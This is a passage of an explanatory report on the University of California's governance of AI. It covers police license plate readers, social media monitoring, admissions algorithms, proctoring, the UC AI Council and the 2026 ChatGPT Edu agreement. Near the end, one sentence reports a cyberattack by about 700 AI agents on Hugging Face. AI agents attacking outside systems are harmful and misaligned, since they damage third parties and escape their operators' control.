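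The 2021 report names six campuses that used license plate readers and stored the data: Irvine, Los Angeles, Merced, Riverside, San Diego and Santa Barbara. Many campuses used the readers for parking. The readers appeal to police because a few cameras can check far more cars than officers could. In 2014, they helped catch a suspect in a series of highway shootings in Kansas City. But research on how often they find wanted vehicles was mixed at best, and misread plates had led police to stop innocent drivers at gunpoint. Police could also use the readers to record who attended a protest.

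The policing subcommittee wanted UC to define acceptable uses of the readers, forbid the monitoring of protesters without suspicion, and report regularly to the public. It also wanted people at UC to have the right to find out what police databases held about them. It did not ask UC to remove the readers or propose a limit on how long UC could keep the data.

Most of the later controversy has been about sharing license plate data. SB 34, a 2015 state law, allows a public agency to share this data only with another public agency. According to Secure Justice's *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, the state attorney general explained in 2023 that this excludes federal and out-of-state agencies, and in 2025 sued the city of El Cajon for refusing to stop sharing with them.

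UC police appear to have shared data with such agencies too. Hoodline's *UC License Plates, Border Patrol Pings* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of local reporting, cites a *Merced Sun-Star* report that UC Merced's police had shared data with nine federal agencies, including a Border Patrol sector, and 187 out-of-state entities. Audit logs showed that outside agencies had searched campus databases, sometimes in large batches, though an agency with access did not necessarily use it. UC told reporters it was reviewing its policies. A Berkeley spokesman said campus police there did not permit sharing for immigration enforcement.

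Two campuses issued new rules in May 2026. UC San Diego's *Automated License Plate Reader Policy (Police Department)* (2026) allows officers to use the readers for a fixed list of purposes, including felonies, stalking, stolen vehicles, serious accidents and missing people. California agencies that want data for their own cases must formally request it, giving a case number and a reason. Federal immigration authorities get no access without a court order or judicial warrant.

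UC Merced's interim policy, *Automated License Plate Recognition Systems and Information* (2026), gives campus police more latitude, letting them use the readers for any "lawful public safety or law enforcement need". Its rules for outsiders are stricter, since only California agencies may receive data, and no outside police force may search the database unless the law or a court requires it or the person concerned consents.

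Both campuses normally delete the data after 60 days. The Daily Bruin (2026) reported in February that UCLA kept its images for the same period but could share them with other public agencies for any "legal purpose". That limit is weak if the other agency passes the data on. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) named the Los Angeles police among the departments that had repeatedly shared plate data with federal agencies.

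The San Diego and Merced policies do some of what the subcommittee wanted. Each campus must review privacy and security before installing a system and after any major change, including a new use of AI. But neither policy provides for regular public reports on police use or gives people a right to see their own records. San Diego officers must check a license plate by eye before making an arrest or seeking a warrant, but the rule does not expressly cover traffic stops, where a misread plate can be most dangerous.

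Even a clear rule may fail if nobody checks the logs. Secure Justice, a privacy group, examined ten Northern California agencies, none of them at UC, and found that out-of-state or federal agencies had searched data from nine of them. By September 2026, the state legislature had failed five times to pass stricter rules for cameras made by Flock, a large vendor, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

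### Social media monitoring

The policing subcommittee advised that UC police "should not use social media data", although posts can help police identify a suspect, find evidence of a crime or learn that someone may be planning violence. Companies also sell schools and universities software that scans posts for signs of suicidal thoughts. The subcommittee objected that such software collects information about people who have never had any contact with the police, and that police had used it to monitor lawful protests. One vendor, Banjo, had taken data from people's accounts through disguised apps.

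The advice was not entirely consistent, since the same chapter asks UC police to disclose any use of social media data and accepts that posts may be useful in investigating particular crimes. A complete ban would also be hard to enforce. UC can refuse to buy monitoring software, but there is no contract to review when an officer looks up a suspect from a personal account.

There was little evidence of what UC police were doing. The subcommittee pointed to a 2020 student strike at UC Santa Cruz, when police apparently had access to a federal data-sharing platform and some students told journalists that officers seemed to know who they were. The campus denied tracking students or strikers. Access to the platform doesn't prove that police were monitoring social media.

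The subcommittee wanted UC to assess every police AI tool before buying it, list it publicly, review it periodically and retire it if it conflicted with the eight principles. Officers could not use a tool that UC had not approved.

### The 2024 attack at UCLA

UCLA's police planned to use all three technologies after a mob attacked a pro-Palestinian encampment on the night of April 30, 2024. Police took three hours to end the violence and made no arrests at the time. According to *To find masked mob members who attacked UCLA camp* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), detectives intended to compare the attackers' faces with photos on the internet and social media, and to check plate reader data for cars near campus.

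A campus is unlikely to have a much stronger case for using the technology than this one. The crime was serious, the police had hundreds of images, and the FBI had used similar methods to identify people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021. Fight for the Future's *From protests to airports* (2024) objected that police could identify peaceful protesters in the same footage, and that those protesters might then face discipline or stay away from future protests.

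A three-year moratorium that began in October 2021 would still have been in force. The detectives' plan suggests that UCLA either had no such moratorium or did not think it applied. But the newspaper relied on unnamed law enforcement sources and described what the police intended to do, so its report is weak evidence that they did it. The sources also said that UCLA's small police department was asking other agencies and private companies for the technology. The policing subcommittee had anticipated this in 2021, when it wanted UC to study whether campuses were outsourcing facial recognition.

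### Admissions and financial aid

The student experience subcommittee knew of no UC campus that let software decide whom to admit, but several campuses had long used statistical models to help. These models were typically weighted averages of grades, socioeconomic factors and a human reader's score for the personal statement, with manual adjustments. UC published its admissions criteria but not the models, and it gave rejected applicants no individual explanation.

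An applicant who knows the criteria but not their weights knows fairly little about how she will be scored. Suppose one applicant scores 90 for grades and 60 for her statement, and another scores 80 and 85. If grades count for 80% of the total, the first applicant leads by 84 to 81. If they count for 60%, the second leads by 82 to 78. The subcommittee thought UC could be more open, but worried that consultants would use the details to raise their clients' scores. It acknowledged that consultants can exploit human readers' preferences too.

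The case for more automation was that staff handled tens of thousands of applications per campus, and that a model could make reviews more consistent and expose human bias. Models could also predict how many admitted students would enroll. In financial aid, a fast decision might keep a student from dropping out in the middle of a term.

As in health care, leaving race out of an admissions model does not make it fair, because zip codes can stand in for race. The subcommittee therefore wanted training data that represented UC's applicants, and a person to judge anything the model could not, such as what an applicant had learned from hardship. It was less critical of using AI to direct financial aid to the students whose decision to attend was most likely to be affected by it. This could help UC fill its classes, but a poor student who was certain to attend might receive less aid than a richer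 student who was undecided.

### Warnings from Texas and England

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a program called GRADE in 2013 to help select graduate students. GRADE learned from past decisions and predicted how likely the admissions committee was to accept each new applicant. By one estimate, it cut review time by at least 74%.

GRADE did not admit or reject anyone by itself, but critics argued that its predictions could influence reviewers and that it gave weight to the reputation of an applicant's previous university. If past committees had favored famous universities, the program's predictions would reproduce that preference. This was a plausible source of bias, although the subcommittee cited no measurement of how many applicants it had harmed. The university stopped using GRADE after a public outcry.

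An algorithm used by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, affected far more people in 2020. The pandemic had forced the cancellation of school exams, and Ofqual wanted to keep teachers' generous predictions from inflating grades. For groups of more than 15 students, the algorithm ignored those predictions and assigned grades based on the school's grade distribution over the previous three years and how teachers ranked the current students. Students in smaller groups got the grades their teachers had predicted.

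In a simplified version, suppose 10% of a school's students used to get the top grade, and 20 students now take the subject. The two students the teacher ranks highest get the top grade, and the third gets a lower one, however good her work is.

The algorithm gave 36% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. It disproportionately harmed state schools because it was not applied to small classes, and state schools tended to have larger ones. Ofqual had not been able to test it properly because it had no teacher predictions from earlier years to compare with the results. After widespread complaints, students aged 18 received their teachers' grades, and those aged 16 received either their teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. Leading universities then had more qualified applicants than they could easily take.

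The subcommittee concluded that publishing an understandable model may not be enough to make people trust it. The English case is poor support for this, because Ofqual released only some details, and only after the results. Many students also had good reason to object even if they understood the formula. The case is more useful as a warning about simple models. Ofqual's method was essentially grading on a curve, and UC's weighted averages were no more sophisticated.

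### Chatbots and mental health

Some students accept a college place but never enroll, a problem known as "summer melt". Chatbots can remind them of deadlines and answer questions about housing or financial aid. Georgia State University reported that its chatbot, Pounce, answered more than 200,000 questions in its first summer and that melt fell by 22%, bringing 324 more students to the first day of classes. In a study at a public university in North Carolina, AI-enabled messages raised enrollment by three percentage points. A similar plan at a nearby community college was less successful, partly because the college was short of staff and lacked students' phone numbers.

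Colleges may not need AI to get much of this benefit. The subcommittee also cited research in which text messages increased enrollment by 7% for about $7 per student, while personal counseling increased it by 3% to 5% for $80 to $100. It supported chatbots provided students could opt out, the tools worked on older phones, and UC let students correct or delete their data.

The subcommittee recommended stricter conditions for using AI in mental health. In a trial, a chatbot called Tess reduced symptoms of depression by an average of 28% and anxiety by 18%, and some students may find it easier to confide in software than in a person. But a counseling chatbot that misunderstands slang could miss a student in danger. The subcommittee wanted clinicians to help vet these tools, students to give full consent, and every chatbot to be able to pass a conversation to a human. It also said AI should not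 replace clinicians in diagnosing or prescribing.

### Remote exams and the right to appeal

Most UC campuses had tried remote proctoring by 2021, mainly because the pandemic had moved exams online. Berkeley's business school used Honorlock, San Diego used ProctorU, and Irvine, Davis and UCLA used Respondus. Respondus Monitor records the exam through the student's webcam and flags events for the instructor to review afterward.

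Automatic proctoring can be less intrusive than having a stranger watch the student. The subcommittee suggested that software could run on the student's computer and send video only if it detected something suspicious. But some products had failed to recognize students of color, and others might flag harmless behavior related to a disability, such as unusual typing.

A flag can lead to a misconduct charge. UC lets students contest both grades and charges, and in disciplinary cases the law may require it to. If the software reports that a student looked away from the screen 14 times, she can reply that she has a tic and provide a doctor's letter. If it reports only that her exam was "87% suspicious", she can still appeal, but she has nothing specific to answer, and the instructor cannot explain the accusation either. The same problem arises if software lowers an essay's grade without giving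 reasons.

The subcommittee therefore wanted instructors to tell students about automated grading and proctoring in advance, and to consider whether a class needed them. It recommended that UC adopt student-facing tools only if the university knew enough about their training data and how they had performed in practice to be confident that they would not disadvantage students by race or disability. Students would take part in these decisions. The subcommittee could offer only guidance on several of these matters, because the Academic Senate sets the policy.

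## How UC adopted and carried out the recommendations

Drake adopted the principles and recommendations on October 6, 2021. CITRIS's *UC adopts recommendations for the responsible use of artificial intelligence* gives the date as October 18, which may be when UC announced the adoption.

Adopting the recommendations set a direction for UC but gave the campuses few specific duties. McMillan wrote in the announcement that UC would "take steps to operationalize" them, but did not mention a deadline, a budget or a penalty for a campus that did nothing. UC's binding rules on AI come mainly from older laws and policies on privacy, security, discrimination and similar subjects. UC's *AI Governance and Transparency* tells staff that anything impermissible before AI is still impermissible with it. A campus could therefore be breaking the law if it used a discriminatory hiring tool, but would probably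 not have broken any rule if it bought a harmless tool without assessing it.

UC's claims about how early it acted have grown stronger. In 2021, McMillan called UC "one of the first universities in the nation" to set such principles and a process for governing AI, and Nonnecke used similar words. By March 2024, the University of California's *‘The UC Effect’* (2024) called UC "the first university in the nation" to develop and adopt recommendations of this kind. UC offered no evidence for the stronger claim, so the 2021 wording is safer.

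### The UC AI Council

According to the University of California, Drake created the UC AI Council in May 2022 to help carry out the principles. It had three subcommittees, for training, transparency and risk management. The risk subcommittee was to design a framework for assessing AI-enabled tools and, "time permitting", test it on a few of them.

In March 2024, nearly two years after the council began, UC was still developing its training and its risk tools. It planned to release the training and a website in mid-2024 and the risk tools that fall. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so UC's staff and students had been using generative AI for well over a year before the council had much practical guidance to give them.

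Bustamante has served in both known pairs of council co-chairs, first with Nonnecke and now with Alex Bui, a UCLA professor who works on medical informatics. An undated roster, the CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC AI Council*, lists Nonnecke as co-chair. She had left that role by March 28, 2024, when UC called her a former co-chair, but she was still directing the CITRIS Policy Lab. She therefore left the council before she moved to Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to a speaker biography from NISO, a standards organization for libraries and publishers, she joined the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2025.

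At a UC conference on AI in February 2024, Nonnecke compared UC's potential influence on AI to California's influence on car emissions. The state's strict standards had changed what manufacturers sold elsewhere, and she thought UC could have a similar effect "because we have a lot of purchasing power". To do this, UC would have to make demands of vendors when it buys AI, which was the subject of the first recommendation.

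### Procurement and training

The clearest result of the first recommendation is AI 101, a course meant to teach the basics of AI and how to work with it. The UC AI Council adapted it from UC San Diego's existing training, according to the council's *2023-2024 Annual Report*. The council also held a workshop for more than 200 senior administrators and people who build AI tools.

AI 101 is a useful general course, but the Working Group had described specialized training for procurement officers. The annual report does not give the number of people who took the course or mention the change to procurement policy that the Working Group wanted. UC had also promised case studies on ethics in AI procurement, but the report does not list them among the year's accomplishments.

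The council has members who could help change the rules. The University of California's *AI Council Roster* lists UC's systemwide procurement counsel, who works on standard policies and complex contracts.

### Campus-level councils

The second recommendation asked every campus to set up a council. The UC AI Council "encourages and fosters" such bodies, in the words of the University of California's *AI Communities*, which is weaker than requiring them. UC lists campus-wide groups at six of the ten campuses:

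| Campus | Group | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Provost's Advisory Council on AI | Advises on large AI investments, campus-wide policy and the deployment of new tools |
| Los Angeles | AI Governance Committee | Steers campus strategy, building on the Working Group's recommendations |
| Merced | AI Advisory Council | Guides the evaluation and adoption of AI in teaching, research and administration |
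| Santa Cruz | AI Council | Advises on risks, policy and uses of AI across the campus |
| San Diego | AI Development Workgroup | Exchanges good practice, supports campus projects and promotes safe use |
| Santa Barbara | AI Community of Practice | Shares knowledge and resources |

The first four are fairly close to what the Working Group wanted. The San Diego and Santa Barbara groups seem more for people who already work with AI and want to learn from each other. UC lists no campus-wide group for Davis, Irvine, Riverside or San Francisco, though those campuses may have unlisted groups. Staff from each of UC's health campuses also meet monthly in a Health AI Governance Forum.

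The Working Group wanted faculty, staff and students on every council. Faculty have a formal place at Berkeley, where the council is a joint body of the Academic Senate and the administration, and at Merced, where the two lead it together. UC does not mention student members in its short descriptions of the six councils. Santa Cruz is still reconsidering its arrangements with the Senate.

### Risk assessment

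To carry out the third recommendation, the council produced the UC Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Guide, which is meant to help people evaluate AI in "administrative settings". This scope is narrower than the Working Group's, which included patient care and policing. UC's health forum works with the council on separate guidance for health.

UC had said in March 2024 that it would test its risk methods on tools already in use before finalizing them. The annual report does not describe any such tests or give the number of offices that have used the guide. A count of assessments, with examples of tools that UC changed or rejected as a result, would be better evidence. The guide alone shows that UC has given its staff a method, but not that a typical office follows it before buying software.

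Some parts of UC review their tools, as UCLA's Health AI Council did with the Population Risk Model. But a large academic health system has experts available and its own reasons to check a clinical model, so this example is weak evidence of whether a parking office or an admissions department reviews its tools.

### The public AI database

UC appears not to have built the public database. It does have a Transparency Report, for which a subcommittee surveyed the UC system and interviewed people about how their use of AI had changed since 2021. The report defines "high impact" AI as uses that could significantly affect individuals, units of UC or the university as a whole. The 2021 threshold for the database concerned only individual rights, so the new definition could also include a tool that mainly endangers UC's finances.

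A survey of trends cannot replace a database. Even a thorough survey would not help the student in the GrantRank example contest her result.

UC's *AI Governance and Transparency* page presents the Transparency Report but no database. Its *AI Communities* page still describes documenting risky tools as something the council "aims" to do. UC may have internal inventories, and individual campuses may publish their own, but neither would let the public compare the same kind of tool across the ten campuses.

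### The AI Executive Steering Committee

For 2025, the council planned to expand its focus to "Impact and Innovation" by promoting AI across UC and finding uses that would benefit the whole system. The council now has one subcommittee for risk and transparency and another for innovation and impact. Van Williams, UC's chief information officer, is senior advisor to the second.

James Milliken, Drake's successor as president, sponsors the AI Executive Steering Committee, a newer body with a much wider scope. "Trusted and ethical AI" is one of its areas of work, alongside health, teaching, workforce training, computing infrastructure and partnerships with industry. The co-chairs are Williams; Pradeep Khosla, the chancellor of UC San Diego; and Ahmet Palazoglu, who chaired the Academic Senate in 2025–26.

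UC describes the steering committee and the council side by side and does not say that either reports to the other. The committee looks more senior because it has two chancellors and the president's sponsorship, while staff from UC's compliance office support the council. The University of California's *AI Steering Committee Members* shows that Camille Crittenden, CITRIS's executive director and a co-founder of the CITRIS Policy Lab, is on both, as are UC's chief health data officer, Cora Han, and Rolin Moe, who co-chairs the council's risk subcommittee. The committee also includes two students and some people who have criticized technology, such as Safiya Umoja Noble, author of *Algorithms of Oppression*.

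The overlap should help the council's concerns reach UC's leaders. It also means that some of the same people are responsible for both spreading the use of AI and warning about its risks. This can work only if someone has the authority to delay a popular project, and UC doesn't describe the council as having that authority.

### Generative AI

The Working Group designed its process for tools with a specific purpose, such as predicting missed appointments, but ChatGPT has many uses. A student might use it to practice Spanish verbs, while an aid officer might paste in 40 requests for emergency housing money and ask which are the most urgent. The aid officer is using ChatGPT to do what GrantRank was built to do, but no procurement officer will ask about it because UC already has the license.

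A single assessment at the time of purchase can't cover both uses well. If UC rates ChatGPT by its most dangerous possible use, it will subject Spanish practice to a thorough review, but if it goes by the typical use, it will miss the housing requests. UC could approve the software for ordinary work and require a separate assessment whenever someone wants to use it for decisions about people. The Working Group's distinction between an AI system and an AI-enabled tool fits this approach, but UC would have to find out how its staff were using the software.

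UC has controlled access to AI tools partly by the sensitivity of the data. The UC Office of the President approved its version of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, for the first three of UC's four data protection levels. Staff need permission to use it with data at the fourth, most sensitive level. These limits protect privacy but don't prevent a flawed ranking of applicants based on permitted data.

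UC signed its first systemwide agreement with OpenAI in June 2024, for three years with two optional one-year renewals. Campuses could buy licenses under its terms, which included confidentiality for users' prompts and the answers to them. UC also had to give users terms of use, which each campus could adapt. The University of California's *OpenAI* (2024) lists a project team whose members nearly all worked in technology, security or procurement. It identifies none of them as a representative of students or the Academic Senate.

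Campuses then chose their own AI tools. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* lists faculty and staff licenses at $144 a year each, down from $240. On September 23, 2026, UCLA added Google's Gemini AI to student accounts, which worried some students and professors, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA expands student AI tool access, prompting responsible use, learning concerns* (2026).

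That same month, Farzan (2026) reported in LAist's *CSU went all-in on AI* that UC had no single systemwide AI product and no mandatory AI protocols. UC had had its principles for almost five years by then, but reading them, taking AI 101 and consulting the risk guide were all optional. Farzan's finding covers only rules written for AI; UC's ordinary privacy and discrimination policies were mandatory throughout.

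### What the Academic Senate had asked for

The Academic Senate had already complained about how UC was making decisions on AI. Its workgroup found that administrative technology offices had led most of UC's response, that the Senate's own involvement had been "minimal", and that policies on academic integrity, faculty reviews and data ownership had changed little. The Academic Council, the Senate's executive body, unanimously endorsed these findings in December 2025. They appear in the Senate's *Report of the Academic Senate Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

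The workgroup thought UC would handle AI well only if the administration consulted faculty meaningfully and included them in decisions. It opposed relying on one vendor for research and wanted AI features used in research to be opt-in for faculty. It preferred partnerships that produced open resources to subscriptions for closed products such as OpenAI's.

The workgroup was cautious about claims to know what faculty wanted. A UC survey had classed 89% of faculty as "AI-engaged advocates", but only 6.85% of the people invited had responded. The workgroup also objected to the label, because a professor can use AI enthusiastically in her research and still worry about its effect on her students' writing.

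### The ChatGPT Edu agreement

On November 19, 2026, UC announced a one-year agreement with OpenAI, starting December 1. The agreement costs $1.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times, as cited in the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). It also provides workshops and online courses.

*University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reported that UC's ChatGPT agreement covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, but not UC's hospitals and clinics. By those figures, UC is paying about $2 a person. The fee covers only the basic models, and anyone who wants more advanced ones needs paid credits, which UC gets at a 20% discount. California State University, a separate public system, recently renewed its own ChatGPT agreement for $13 million a year.

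Faculty leaders objected to how UC made the decision and to some of its likely effects. Susannah Scott, who now chairs the Academic Council, wrote to Milliken on October 30 asking him to delay the purchase. She argued that giving every student a tool that can do much of their coursework was "unwise" before faculty had settled how to limit its use, though the council did not oppose AI or giving researchers access to it. The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported the faculty's warning that the agreement could signal "endorsement" of AI "in all courses", including those whose instructors forbid it. The Academic Council also raised concerns about privacy and intellectual property.

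UC administrators and the Academic Council disagree about whether UC consulted the faculty. *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the fullest timeline. In September, administrators told the Regents they were considering systemwide tools from OpenAI or Anthropic, and reportedly said they would consult the Senate before signing. The Academic Council said it learned of the planned purchase on October 21. A UC spokesperson replied that administrators had been discussing the partnership with Senate leaders and other faculty since the spring.

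Both accounts could be true, since people can discuss a partnership for months without seeing the contract. The late notice of the final decision is harder to defend. Scott said the Senate heard of it one hour before the public announcement. In a second letter, on November 20, she wrote that faculty differed on the merits of the agreement but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process".

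UC mainly replied that people were already using AI and would be better off using it on terms UC had negotiated. Williams said OpenAI would not use UC users' data to improve its technology, and that the contract would let UC take legal action if the company caused harm. He had told Scott in October that the negotiations offered a limited chance to get lower prices and stronger protections. Milliken said the agreement did not require anyone to use AI or set academic policy, and that all the chancellors supported it. Faculty can still decide whether to allow AI in their courses, and UC can use other companies' products.

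UC also argued that the agreement was fairer to students who could not afford a subscription. The student regent, a graduate student at Davis, made the same point. This is a good argument for giving everyone some access, but students who can pay for credits will still have better models.

Greg Leazer, who teaches information studies at UCLA, answered that UC had presented a major academic policy as a purchase. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) had argued in October that AI should fall under the Senate's authority. They have a point about the effects on teaching. An instructor can ban ChatGPT from her course, but the ban becomes harder to explain, and probably harder to enforce, when the university has given every student an account. The evidence on learning is inconclusive. Song cited a Harvard study in which physics students learned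 more from a customized AI tutor than in class, and other research that found little benefit. A tutor designed for a course also differs greatly from a general chatbot that will write a student's essay.

### Whether UC applied the 2021 review

UC reported that it had completed a "Supplier Risk Assessment" for the 2024 agreement. The name and the number of security specialists on the team suggest that this was mainly a check on how OpenAI would handle UC's data, which is narrower than the risk and impact assessment the Working Group wanted. UC probably could not have used the council's risk guide, which was not due until that fall.

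The guide was available by November 2026, but the Daily Bruin's account of the new agreement mentions no risk rating, bias test or plan for measuring the effects on students. UC may have done an assessment without publicizing it. If so, the assessment would be worth publishing because it would answer several of the Senate's questions.

UC's public arguments address some of the eight principles. The data terms relate to privacy, equal access relates to shared benefit, and the right to take legal action relates to accountability. The arguments are weaker on appropriateness, because UC showed that many students wanted AI but not that every student needed this product, and weaker still on accuracy and fairness. Safety deserved particular attention because, three days before the announcement, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by failing to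 secure its models. The suit followed a July cyberattack by about 700 of the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software.

UC might still have made the purchase after a full review, since the campus councils might have had no power to block it. But a review would have brought faculty, staff and students into the discussion before UC signed, and the Senate's main complaint was that this did not happen. Campuses still have to decide how to deploy ChatGPT Edu, and Scott wrote that "critical questions" about this remained. The provost's council at Berkeley has a mandate to advise on such decisions, but it is less clear who would advise the four campuses with no listed council.
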